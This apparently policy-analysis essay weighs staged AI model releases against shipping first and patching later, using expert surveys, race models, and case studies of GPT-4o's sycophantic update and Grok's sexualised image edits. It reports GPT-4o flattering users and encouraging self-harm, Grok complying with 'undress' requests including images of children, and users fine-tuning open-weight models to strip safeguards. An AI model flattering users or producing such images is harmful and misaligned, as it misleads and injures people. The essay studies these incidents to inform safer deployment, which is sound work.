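Uuk and colleagues also compared staging with other safety measures, which few studies have done. Several of them work for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. They listed 27 measures from the literature and invited 303 experts to rate them, and 76 did. These experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The experts stated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks. The survey's definition of staged deployment included offering a model through an API before publishing its weights.

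The table gives the share of experts who agreed, somewhat or strongly, for staging and for two measures that did better.

| Risk | Staged deployment | Advanced access for vetted outside researchers | Incident reports and sharing of security information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 59% | 75% | 91% |
| Harm to democratic processes | 51% | 66% | 72% |
| CBRN | 62% | 82% | 91% |
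| Bias and discrimination | 58% | 80% | 70% |

A majority of the experts thought staging would help with every risk, but it ranked 21st of the 27 measures for critical sectors, 22nd for CBRN, and near the middle for the other two risks. Uuk and colleagues also leave it out of the eight measures they recommend as priorities. The experts had more confidence in giving vetted researchers advanced access, which a developer can do as the first stage of a release. Perhaps they valued outside scrutiny more than widening access gradually, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

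Small differences in the table mean little, since the gap between 59% and 62% is two experts. Respondents who did not agree may not have disagreed, because they could also answer that they were neutral, did not know or thought the measure infeasible. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that those most worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The ratings therefore describe staging at its best. A company that stages a release voluntarily can shorten the stages in response to a rival's launch without objection from a regulator.

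Experts who commented on staging named several limits, including that some harms appear only at scale. A hundred people who use a model to write political posts won't change an election, and each request may look harmless on its own. The rare-harm calculation doesn't help here, because the harm comes from many uses together and has no fixed rate per use. This might explain why staging scored lowest on democratic processes, although most other measures also scored lower there.

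Attackers can also wait for general release. Someone planning a fraud doesn't need preview access if the model will be generally available in three months, and misusing it early might only alert the developer. The delay hinders them only if somebody uses it to patch software, improve the filters or prepare the likely victims.

Staged release may also create false assurance. A preview with few reported problems may persuade the developer and the public that a model is safe when its early users were too few or too well behaved to reveal its faults. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that measures against risk can themselves be sources of risk. A developer can reduce the risk of false assurance by publishing how many uses it observed, what kinds of people used the model, and any problems it found.

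The last limit is unequal access. Early users can repair their systems and improve their products while everyone else waits, and those left waiting may be the least able to defend themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population already uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A preview for large companies in rich countries would widen that gap. The problem is smaller where early users repair shared software, since everyone who installs the update benefits.

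### Staging before a release of weights

Staging is especially valuable for open-weight models because developers can't recall weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

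Casper and colleagues count staged deployment among five kinds of technical safeguard for open-weight models. Partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses, then change its safeguards or release plan before releasing the model fully. Casper and colleagues compare four earlier reviews, three of which also include staging. But they describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited, and say that staging still has open problems.

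An open-weight model can also look safer during a hosted stage than it will be once the developer publishes the weights, because the developer's filters stop working at that point. Users can then fine-tune the model, which sometimes makes it behave harmfully even when the training data is harmless. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

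Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should attack the model as a hostile user would, by fine-tuning it and trying to remove its refusals. The developer can also offer fine-tuning through an API as an intermediate stage. Several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite exposed weaknesses through this kind of fine-tuning, so developers can find at least some of these problems while they still control access.

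Developers can often fix a problem found in a hosted model by adding a filter. With an open-weight model, they have to change the model itself, and Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data is more promising. Researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats this way, and one filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another attempt, with gpt-oss, did not work. Researchers don't yet know whether filtering training data can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones.

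If a developer discovers only during a hosted stage that its model has dangerous knowledge, it may have to retrain the model from scratch or keep the weights private. Either choice is expensive, and a company that has already promised the weights to customers will be tempted to publish them anyway. It can reduce that temptation by testing for such knowledge early in training and by not promising a release date. Even then, Casper and colleagues expect that a determined user with enough data can undo any safeguard built into the weights, so these safeguards can at most make their removal slow and expensive.

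## How it differs from shipping first and patching later

Most developers of hosted models watch how people use a model after release and correct what goes wrong, whether they release it in stages or to everyone on the first day. The two approaches differ in who has access while there is still little evidence about harm. In a staged deployment, only the first users have the model until the developer has looked for problems and found the results good enough to admit more people. When a developer ships first, everyone can use the model unless somebody shows that it does harm.

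Elon Musk summed up the patching approach in January 2026, when his company xAI faced criticism over images its chatbot, Grok, had made. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk said hostile prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, and added, "If that happens, we fix the bug immediately."

### The argument for staging

The argument that staging is better than patching has four premises:

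1. Some harms remain after the developer has patched the model.
2. A limited release reveals some of these harms before a general release would cause them on a large scale.
3. The developer will act on what it sees.
4. Announcing the limits publicly lets other people prepare and hold the developer to its word.

Patching a model changes its later outputs but doesn't remove those it has already produced. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that researchers found sexualised pictures of children in a sample of images Grok had posted on the social network X. X tightened its limits on 14 January, but 29% of those pictures were still accessible there the next day. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct link could still open it.

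A critic can reply that delay also does harm that a later release can't undo. When Hugging Face came under attack in July 2026, it defended itself with an open-weight model that was already public, and a better model released in September would have come too late. But a developer can hold back one ability, such as editing photographs of real people, and release the rest of the model. This works less well when the dangerous ability is also the useful one, as with finding software flaws. Waiting will then hurt some defenders, and the developer has to weigh that harm against the harm that attackers would do.

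A general release reveals more harms than early stages do, and reveals them faster, because the model gets far more use. OpenAI's tests and a small trial failed to stop a fault in GPT-4o that became obvious within two days of the full release. This is a good argument for patching later when the harm is mild and reversible, but a poor one when the harm is severe, because a general release finds faults by exposing many people to them. The argument for staging also holds if only some harms appear early.

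The premise that the developer will act is harder to defend. A company that ignores warnings before a launch can also ignore them between stages. The best reply is that stopping is easier early on, because halting a preview disappoints a few customers who knew it was a trial, while withdrawing a finished product upsets everyone who relies on it. A fairly careful company is therefore more likely to stop during a preview, but a careless one may not stop at either point.

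If a developer publishes a specific enough deployment plan, outsiders can see when the company breaks it, and customers and regulators can ask why. The plan is still voluntary, so it isn't binding and the company can always rewrite it. OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 had no thresholds, so there was little in it that the company could have broken.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model flatter users. The new version praised them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and changed how the model used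 memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how models should behave, discourages it. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The results of the tests it did run mostly looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions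 and released the new version, which it later described as the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about another 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. That is an upper limit on how many people were exposed, since some of them won't have opened ChatGPT during the roughly five days the episode lasted. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people were harmed.

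The fault got through even though OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A trial ten times the size with the same measurements would probably have misled OpenAI in the same way and made it more confident. A stage that included a test for sycophancy would have had a much better chance of catching the fault. So would one that asked users to describe the model in their own words, since the expert testers noticed something by talking to it. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to offer an opt-in trial in some cases for users who want to give direct feedback, and to treat problems of behaviour as grounds to block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

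### Grok's image editing

xAI had much clearer warnings about Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, which xAI owns. Some of them would not be named, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions. According to two people, X's safety teams repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone from spring 2025 onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Users complained as well, and one post about it in June got more than 27 million views. In August, as TechSpot reports, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. Its safety team had two or three members for most of the year.

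In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, used a broader definition and estimated about three million over eleven days. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which would mean more than 23,000 in total, though with so few cases sampling error alone could move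 that total by about a fifth in either direction.

The number of users is a poor measure of exposure here. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but most of the harm fell on the people in the photographs, who need not have used Grok. Early users of a model can accept its risks only for themselves.

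X fixed the problem slowly and incompletely. Newswav dates the editing feature to 29 December. Conger and colleagues report that X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January X added technical limits on undressing people, but these did not cover Grok's own app and website. X had promised to block such images only where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test that nine reporters ran after X announced its new limits. Grok still sometimes made such images, even when the reporters warned that the person did not consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such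 material was still on Grok's website in June and disappeared only after journalists asked about it.

A limited release to ordinary users would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If one image in 200 is a sexualised image of a child, as in the non-profit's sample, 600 images give a 95% chance of at least one. Even before the surge, Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day, or 600 in less than half an hour. Perhaps such requests were rarer before Musk's post drew attention to the feature, but even at a tenth of the rate, Grok would have posted enough images for a 95% chance in about four hours. Outsiders could measure the wider problem too. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire.

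But if the former employees are right, xAI already knew by December what people would ask for and how often Grok would comply, so it had little left to find out. The sensible course was to block the editing of real people into sexual images before anyone outside the company had the tool. A staged release would have been a poor substitute. If X had held Grok to its December output and the share of sexualised images had been the same, Grok would still have made well over 100,000 sexualised images of women in nine days. That is a fourteenth of the actual number, but still a terrible result.

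Both products did well on the measures that companies usually watch, so a developer that judged its stages by popularity would have gone ahead with both. GPT-4o's trial users approved of it. Daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, and X's head of product reported record engagement.

### Public acknowledgement

OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little. Users therefore had no particular reason to be wary of a chatbot that had started to agree with them. OpenAI disclosed more afterwards, in two accounts. Willison (2025), in a blog entry named after the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared that account to a good report on a service outage, though he had found the first "relatively thin".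 Other developers could learn from the second account that a signal based on user approval may outweigh the rest of a model's training, but by then people had already used the faulty version.

xAI's response was much less informative. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that the company had been silent for days, and that an apparent apology was text that Grok had generated because a user asked for it. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes another post from Grok's account, about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. A chatbot can write a convincing apology whether or not anyone at the company has decided to change anything, so posts like these are no substitute for a statement from a named person.

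An announcement before the launch would have been more useful. UK law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it significantly changes its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. If X had announced in November that every user would soon be able to alter other people's photographs, Ofcom could have asked for the assessment while there was still time to change the plan. Enforcement has been slow. In mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

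Announcing a capability can also help rivals and attackers. Rivals learn that the capability is possible, which may be all a hesitant laboratory needs to know before it spends money on the same thing, and attackers may learn what to look for. A general launch would reveal the same facts, so the main drawback of an announcement is that it reveals them sooner. If a company announces a preview in April instead of launching in July, its rivals learn three months earlier, but defenders also gain three months to prepare. The announcement is worthwhile if defenders can do more with that time than rivals and attackers can. The developer can make that more likely by describing what the model does but not how it was trained. Software maintainers can prepare for a model that finds flaws in browsers without knowing its training recipe.

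Public caution can also take the place of evidence. When a company announces that a model is too dangerous for general use, outsiders can't try the model, so they have to trust the company about the danger and the limits. The announcement is also good publicity, which academics suspected OpenAI of seeking with GPT-2. The partners' studies of GPT-2 eventually gave outsiders evidence to judge.

Legal reporting duties don't automatically solve this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual reports without assessing Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the European Commission, whose investigation was still open in December 2026, should stop platforms from choosing which of their connected services to assess.

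### What outsiders need to see

To judge whether a preview is a real stage, an outsider should first look at what the developer promised to measure. The plan should name particular harms and how the developer will look for them, because satisfaction scores, speed and active users would suit any product launch. The developer should also set its standard before the preview, since afterwards it can choose one that it has already met.

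Disagreement is the most revealing thing a developer can publish after a preview. If OpenAI had released only its test results for GPT-4o, outsiders would have seen good scores and satisfied trial users. Its account was informative because OpenAI admitted that some testers had doubts and that it overruled them. Developers should routinely record such warnings and their reasons for going ahead, including for releases that turn out well.

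Developers should also publish what they changed between stages and when. A pattern over several releases is better evidence than one preview that staging affects a company's decisions, because a safe model would pass a preview without any changes, and a single delay may only mean that the company ran short of servers. If a company has staged ten releases and never delayed a step, tightened a filter or turned away a group of customers because of what it found, it is probably just following a launch schedule. If its delays follow findings it has published, those findings are probably influencing its releases.

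A developer can't publish everything, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers and some customers won't want to be named. Somebody outside the company therefore has to see the confidential part. In a survey by Uuk and colleagues, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective. Between 63% and 83% said the same of outside reviews of how a company tests for dangerous abilities, and 66% to 75% said it of whistleblower protection. Such protection matters in cases like Grok's, where the public learned of the internal warnings largely from former employees, some of whom feared professional retaliation.

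### Differences of degree and of kind

For much of what developers release, staging and patching differ mainly in degree. The GPT-4o update is a good example. OpenAI could restore the old version within a day, and people didn't need months to prepare for a chatbot that flattered them. Expanding from the small trial to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone would have been much the same process at a slower pace, but it could still have spared many people. Five days with 500 million users is as much exposure as 500 days with 5 million, so a 1% stage could have taken far longer to find the fault and still have done less harm.

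Staged deployment differs from shipping first and patching later more in its default than in its speed. OpenAI had mixed evidence about GPT-4o and launched it because the doubts were not strong enough to stop the launch. A company that required a good reason to widen access could have waited, given the same test results and uneasy testers. The two companies might look identical from the outside until they first faced unclear evidence.

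Staged deployment also differs in kind from patching later when a patch can no longer help, as after a developer has published a model's weights. A patch can also come too late for a hosted model that can write working exploits. If attackers and software maintainers get access on the same day, a filter added a week later won't remove the exploits attackers already have or give maintainers back the time they needed to repair their software.

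## The objection that restraint moves risk to other developers

A developer that gives software maintainers early access to a model can keep attackers from using that model, but not other developers' models. Critics of staged deployment argue that when one developer withholds a capability or slows down, some or all of the harm it is trying to prevent will happen anyway through other developers, perhaps in a worse form.

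### Attackers, customers and the lead

The objection combines three claims that each need their own evidence. Attackers may switch to another model, customers may move to a rival, and the technical lead and influence over how the industry behaves may pass to a less careful lab.

How much risk shifts to other developers depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable model, how well its safeguards hold, and how many attackers switch. Open-weight models are a few months behind, and their safeguards are weak. Price is unlikely to stop anyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports AISI's estimate that, at advertised prices, one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a large model privately is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most criminals would have to rent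 access from someone who has them. There is very little evidence on how many attackers switch. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track who uses open-weight models and for what, and a company that bans a fraudster's account rarely learns where the fraudster goes next.

Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This is plausible, but measuring the loss would require sales figures from before and after a rival's launch and an estimate of how many customers return. Losing customers also doesn't in itself make AI less safe. If a bank moves its customer-service software to a rival for two months, little harm follows unless the rival's model treats the bank's customers worse or the rival uses the revenue to build dangerous models sooner.

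The claim about the lead is the hardest to test, because it concerns how rivals change their speed and precautions when a careful lab holds back. The claim is a stronger objection to pausing development than to limiting a release, because a lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to build the next one. With fewer customers to serve, the lab may have more computing power for research, though less revenue to pay for it.

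A limited release could still affect the race in other ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a company's announcement of a breakthrough pressures competitors to respond with their own releases, often by cutting planned safety tests short. A public preview is such an announcement, even if hardly anyone can use the model. A careful lab that falls behind may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict these choices once the researchers accounted for the players' positions and the history of the game. But the analysis was exploratory, and a volunteer in a game has much less to lose than a company.

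### The displacement rate

Climate policy has a similar problem, called carbon leakage. If one country taxes emissions from steelworks, some production may move to countries without the tax. Economists measure leakage by dividing the rise in emissions abroad that the tax causes by the fall at home. If the tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and raises them abroad by 20 tonnes, the leakage rate is 20%, and the world emits 80 tonnes less.

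The same calculation for AI gives a displacement rate:

displacement rate = risk added at other developers because of the restraint ÷ risk removed at the restrained developer

If displacement is 40%, restraint prevents 60% of the harm it appears to prevent. At 100% it prevents none, and above 100% it increases total harm. Displacement can exceed 100% if the rival's safeguards are bad enough, just as leakage can if the foreign steelworks are dirtier than the ones they replace.

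The rate counts only harm that occurs elsewhere because of the restraint. If a fraudster already prefers a rival's model because its filters are weak, the careful lab's restraint neither prevents nor moves that fraud, so it doesn't count. The attackers who gain most from weak safeguards will often have chosen the rival anyway, so attackers who switch are unlikely to push the rate above 100% on their own. That is more likely if restraint speeds up a careless rival or gives it money and influence.

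Carbon is an imperfect comparison because timing matters much more for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether a steelworks emits it in January or May, but a model that finds software flaws does less damage if it is released in May instead of January and maintainers have used the delay to fix those flaws. Economists can also estimate a steelworks' emissions from the fuel it burns, whereas nobody has a count of the attacks a withheld model would have enabled.

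### Who is delayed

Commey models the claim about attackers mathematically, comparing four options for a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model: keep access controlled, give the model to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. The other actors are sophisticated attackers (such as state agencies and well-funded criminal groups), opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

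While the laboratory restricts its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Commey combines these routes into one rate for each group. A group with rate λ takes 1/λ years on average to get a substitute, and its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In the main example, the rate is 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After six months, sophisticated attackers would have about a 38% chance of having a substitute, and defenders about a 30% chance.

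Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they get substitutes for the restricted model faster than defenders do. For example, a state agency may be able to steal a model's weights, while a small hospital can't. In that case, immediate release would add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers', provided that the model is equally useful to both. If the model is much more useful to attackers, release can add more to their abilities instead. In one of Commey's examples, attackers get substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from the capability, so release adds slightly more to the attackers' abilities.

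The objection that attackers will switch to a substitute is much stronger for professionals than for opportunistic amateurs. Amateurs have few ways to get a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. Commey shows that broad release can become better than controlled access if professionals find substitutes fast enough. But if amateurs would do enough damage with a released model, controlled access remains better however quickly professionals find substitutes.

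For the policy of giving defenders the model first, Commey adds a deployment rate, μ, which measures how quickly the chosen defenders turn access into working protection. The chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute, and before a window of τ years ends, is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the main example μ is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average, and a six-month window succeeds about 60% of the time. Even an unlimited window would succeed 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes act first. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it barely raises that rate. Coverage also matters, because a fast repair at one bank doesn't protect the others. Commey assumes the selected defenders have 48% of the reach that defenders would have after an open release.

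On these numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than publishing the weights with safeguards, and much better than permanent control. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

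How often controlled access was the best option depended more on the amount of amateur misuse than on the speed of professional attackers. It was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least amateur misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. With the slowest professional attackers it was best in 25.3% of cases, compared with 12.9% with the fastest.

All the inputs are illustrative, and Commey points out that nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. AISI's lag of four to seven months is the gap between release dates, not that search time. A bigger problem for the present question is that the calculation assumes the groups find substitutes independently and at random times, so it leaves out events that reach everyone at once, such as the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. It also assumes that rivals don't react to the restraint, so the results don't show how restraint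 affects customers or the lead. Finally, Commey's model treats public release as publishing weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI usually widen hosted access and keep their filters. Commey's argument for releasing early therefore applies only in part to the previews that most critics have in mind.

### A head start without rivals

Commey cites *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models the defender-first window as a game. A lab decides how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Each week, the defender tries to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it. The attacker tries to find the flaw, build an exploit and use it, or to work backwards from the patch once it ships. The defender has more steps to complete, and users take about nine more weeks to install the patch after it ships.

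When both sides always had the newest model, better models did not help the defender. As model ability rose from GPT-4o's level to Claude Mythos Preview's, attacks increased from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first brought attacks back down to 0.27 per round, and the best head start was 24 weeks. Withholding the model from both sides had no such benefit, because it gave the defender no lead over the attacker.

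A defender-first window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the pair of successive models. These percentages are limited evidence because the abilities in the game are estimates from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. What the lab loses by delaying is also an assumption, and the simulations vary only the ability estimates.

More importantly, the game has only one lab. Nobody can switch to another company's model, so the attacker stays a generation behind until the lab decides otherwise. If a rival published a comparable model in week 17, the defender would lose the advantage for the last seven of the 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. Their result is good evidence that a head start helps, but it can't show how often a rival will cut one short.

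### What a race does to precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivalry as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is s, the AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team also has a level of enmity, e. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

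If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety when that value is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. With two teams and enmity (e) halved to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

Information raises the risk for the same two teams to 67%, whether each knows only its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams generally increases the risk, but it makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for far more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

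Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that commits to full safety whatever the others do, but their model can be used to analyze this case. The table covers two teams, with μ and e both set to 1. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's. One team raises its safety from 0.5 to 1.

| The rival's behaviour | Risk of disaster before | Risk after | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
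| Keeps its safety at 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 75% |
| Chooses the safety level that now suits it best | 50% | 12% | −51% |
| Takes no precautions, before or after | 94% | 100% | 200% |

If the rival adjusts, it raises its safety to about 0.82, because it no longer needs to cut so many corners to beat a slower opponent. It then wins two races in three, so the lead has passed to the less careful team, but the risk has fallen by three quarters. If the rival is completely reckless, the careful team's restraint does harm. That team used to win one race in eight, and half of those wins ended well, but now it never wins. Critics therefore need to show more than that the lead will pass to someone else, because the risk also depends on how careless the new leader is and whether it takes more care once ahead.

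A more recent model gives a result between these extremes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three labs that each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is a scenario rather than an estimate. If one lab almost stops this research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

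The other labs have slowed down too, so the missing 73% is not displacement. Under Gan's formula, the risk would have been about 61% if they had carried on as before. Their slowdown lowered it further, so the displacement rate is negative. Most of the danger remains because two of the three labs are still racing. The rivals' reaction depends on the size of the commercial prize. Gan finds that if the prize is less than three times what a lab would be worth without it, they speed up in response to a small amount of restraint.

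Rivals can respond only to restraint they can see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger gets too high. If they find out slowly enough, both may race on until disaster. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing how capable a rival is can make a team cut corners, because knowing that a rival has stopped is different information and can make stopping safe. In a similar game, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms race when the danger is low, and that at intermediate levels they may settle into either racing or slowing down together. A firm that doesn't believe in the danger is therefore unlikely to follow a careful one.

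### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a model that finds and exploits software flaws. It gives the model to maintainers and withholds it from everyone else for six months. After four months, a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Of the attackers, 30% can switch to it at once. The other 70% would need more than two months to get it working, so they wait for the first lab's general release. The average delay is:

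(0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 6) = 5.4 months

Defenders have lost 0.6 of their six months, or 10%, to the rival. If the attackers who switch do as much harm with the rival's model as they would have done with the lab's, the displacement rate is also 10%. If the rival's weaker safeguards let them do three times as much harm, the rate is 30%. It would reach 100% only if they did ten times as much harm and all of them would otherwise have used the lab's model.

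An average over attackers can be misleading, because those who switch fastest are probably the most capable. If that 30% would cause 80% of the damage, the delay weighted by damage is only 4.4 months. If 30% of attackers had already stolen a comparable model before the preview began, and everyone else could switch when the rival arrived, the average delay would be 2.8 months.

The next table shows how the average delay changes with the rival's arrival and the share of attackers who can switch at once.

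| Rival arrives after | 30% can switch | 70% can switch | All can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.5 months | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 2 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 5.4 months | 4.6 months | 4 months |
| 6 months or more | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

A rival model released during the preview ruins defenders' head start only if many attackers can switch to it, so the lack of evidence on switching is a serious gap. Two people who agree that open-weight models are four months behind can still disagree about whether a six-month preview gives defenders four months or nearly six.

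How quickly maintainers repair flaws during the delay matters at least as much. Suppose they repair 10% of the flaws each month. Attackers who switch after four months find 40% of the flaws repaired, and those who wait find 60% repaired. The average is 54%, compared with 60% without a rival. If maintainers work half as fast, the average is 27%. If they repair nothing, the same attacks happen 5.4 months later.

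In this example, defenders lose 27 percentage points if the speed of repair is halved, but only 6 if the rival's lag is halved from four months to two. If every attacker could switch at once, defenders would lose 20 points from the shorter lag. A lab can't control when its rival releases a model, but it can choose partners who will make repairs, and it can help pay for the work.

### When the objection succeeds

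The objection holds completely when the attackers who matter already have an adequate substitute. Commey gives the example of a state that has built or stolen a comparable model. Withholding another model doesn't reduce that state's abilities, and it may leave defenders with worse tools. The objection also holds if attackers must wait but nobody uses the time, unless the delay is valuable in itself. By November 2019, larger language models were already public, so the objection applied to most of what OpenAI could still have gained by withholding GPT-2.

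The objection should usually succeed in part. When a rival releases a model during the preview, the professionals switch to it, but many amateurs don't. Restraint is then worth less than the length of the preview suggests, and the developer should claim less for it.

The objection also hardly applies to some harms. A rival's release can cut short the time defenders have to prepare, but it can't undo fixes that users have already installed. Restraint also doesn't shift faults specific to one product to other developers. If OpenAI had held back the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, other companies' chatbots would not have become more flattering as a result.

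Showing that restraint makes things worse takes much more evidence than showing that it achieves less than the lab claims, but critics often go from the second claim to the first. At a displacement rate of 60%, the lab has overstated its achievement but has still prevented 40% of the harm. To show that restraint backfired through displacement, a critic would have to show that a rival sped up because of it, that a careless lab gained resources and did damage with them, or that attackers moved to a model with which they did much more harm.

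Restraint can also fail when the displacement rate is well below 100%, because it causes harm of its own. Suppose a preview prevents 100 attacks and displacement brings back 60 of them, but 50 more succeed because defenders outside the preview lacked the model. Displacement alone would have left 40 fewer attacks than without restraint, but the extra 50 bring the total to ten more. The harm to excluded defenders is the part of Commey's argument that supporters of staging should take most seriously, and they can answer it by admitting more defenders without admitting everyone.

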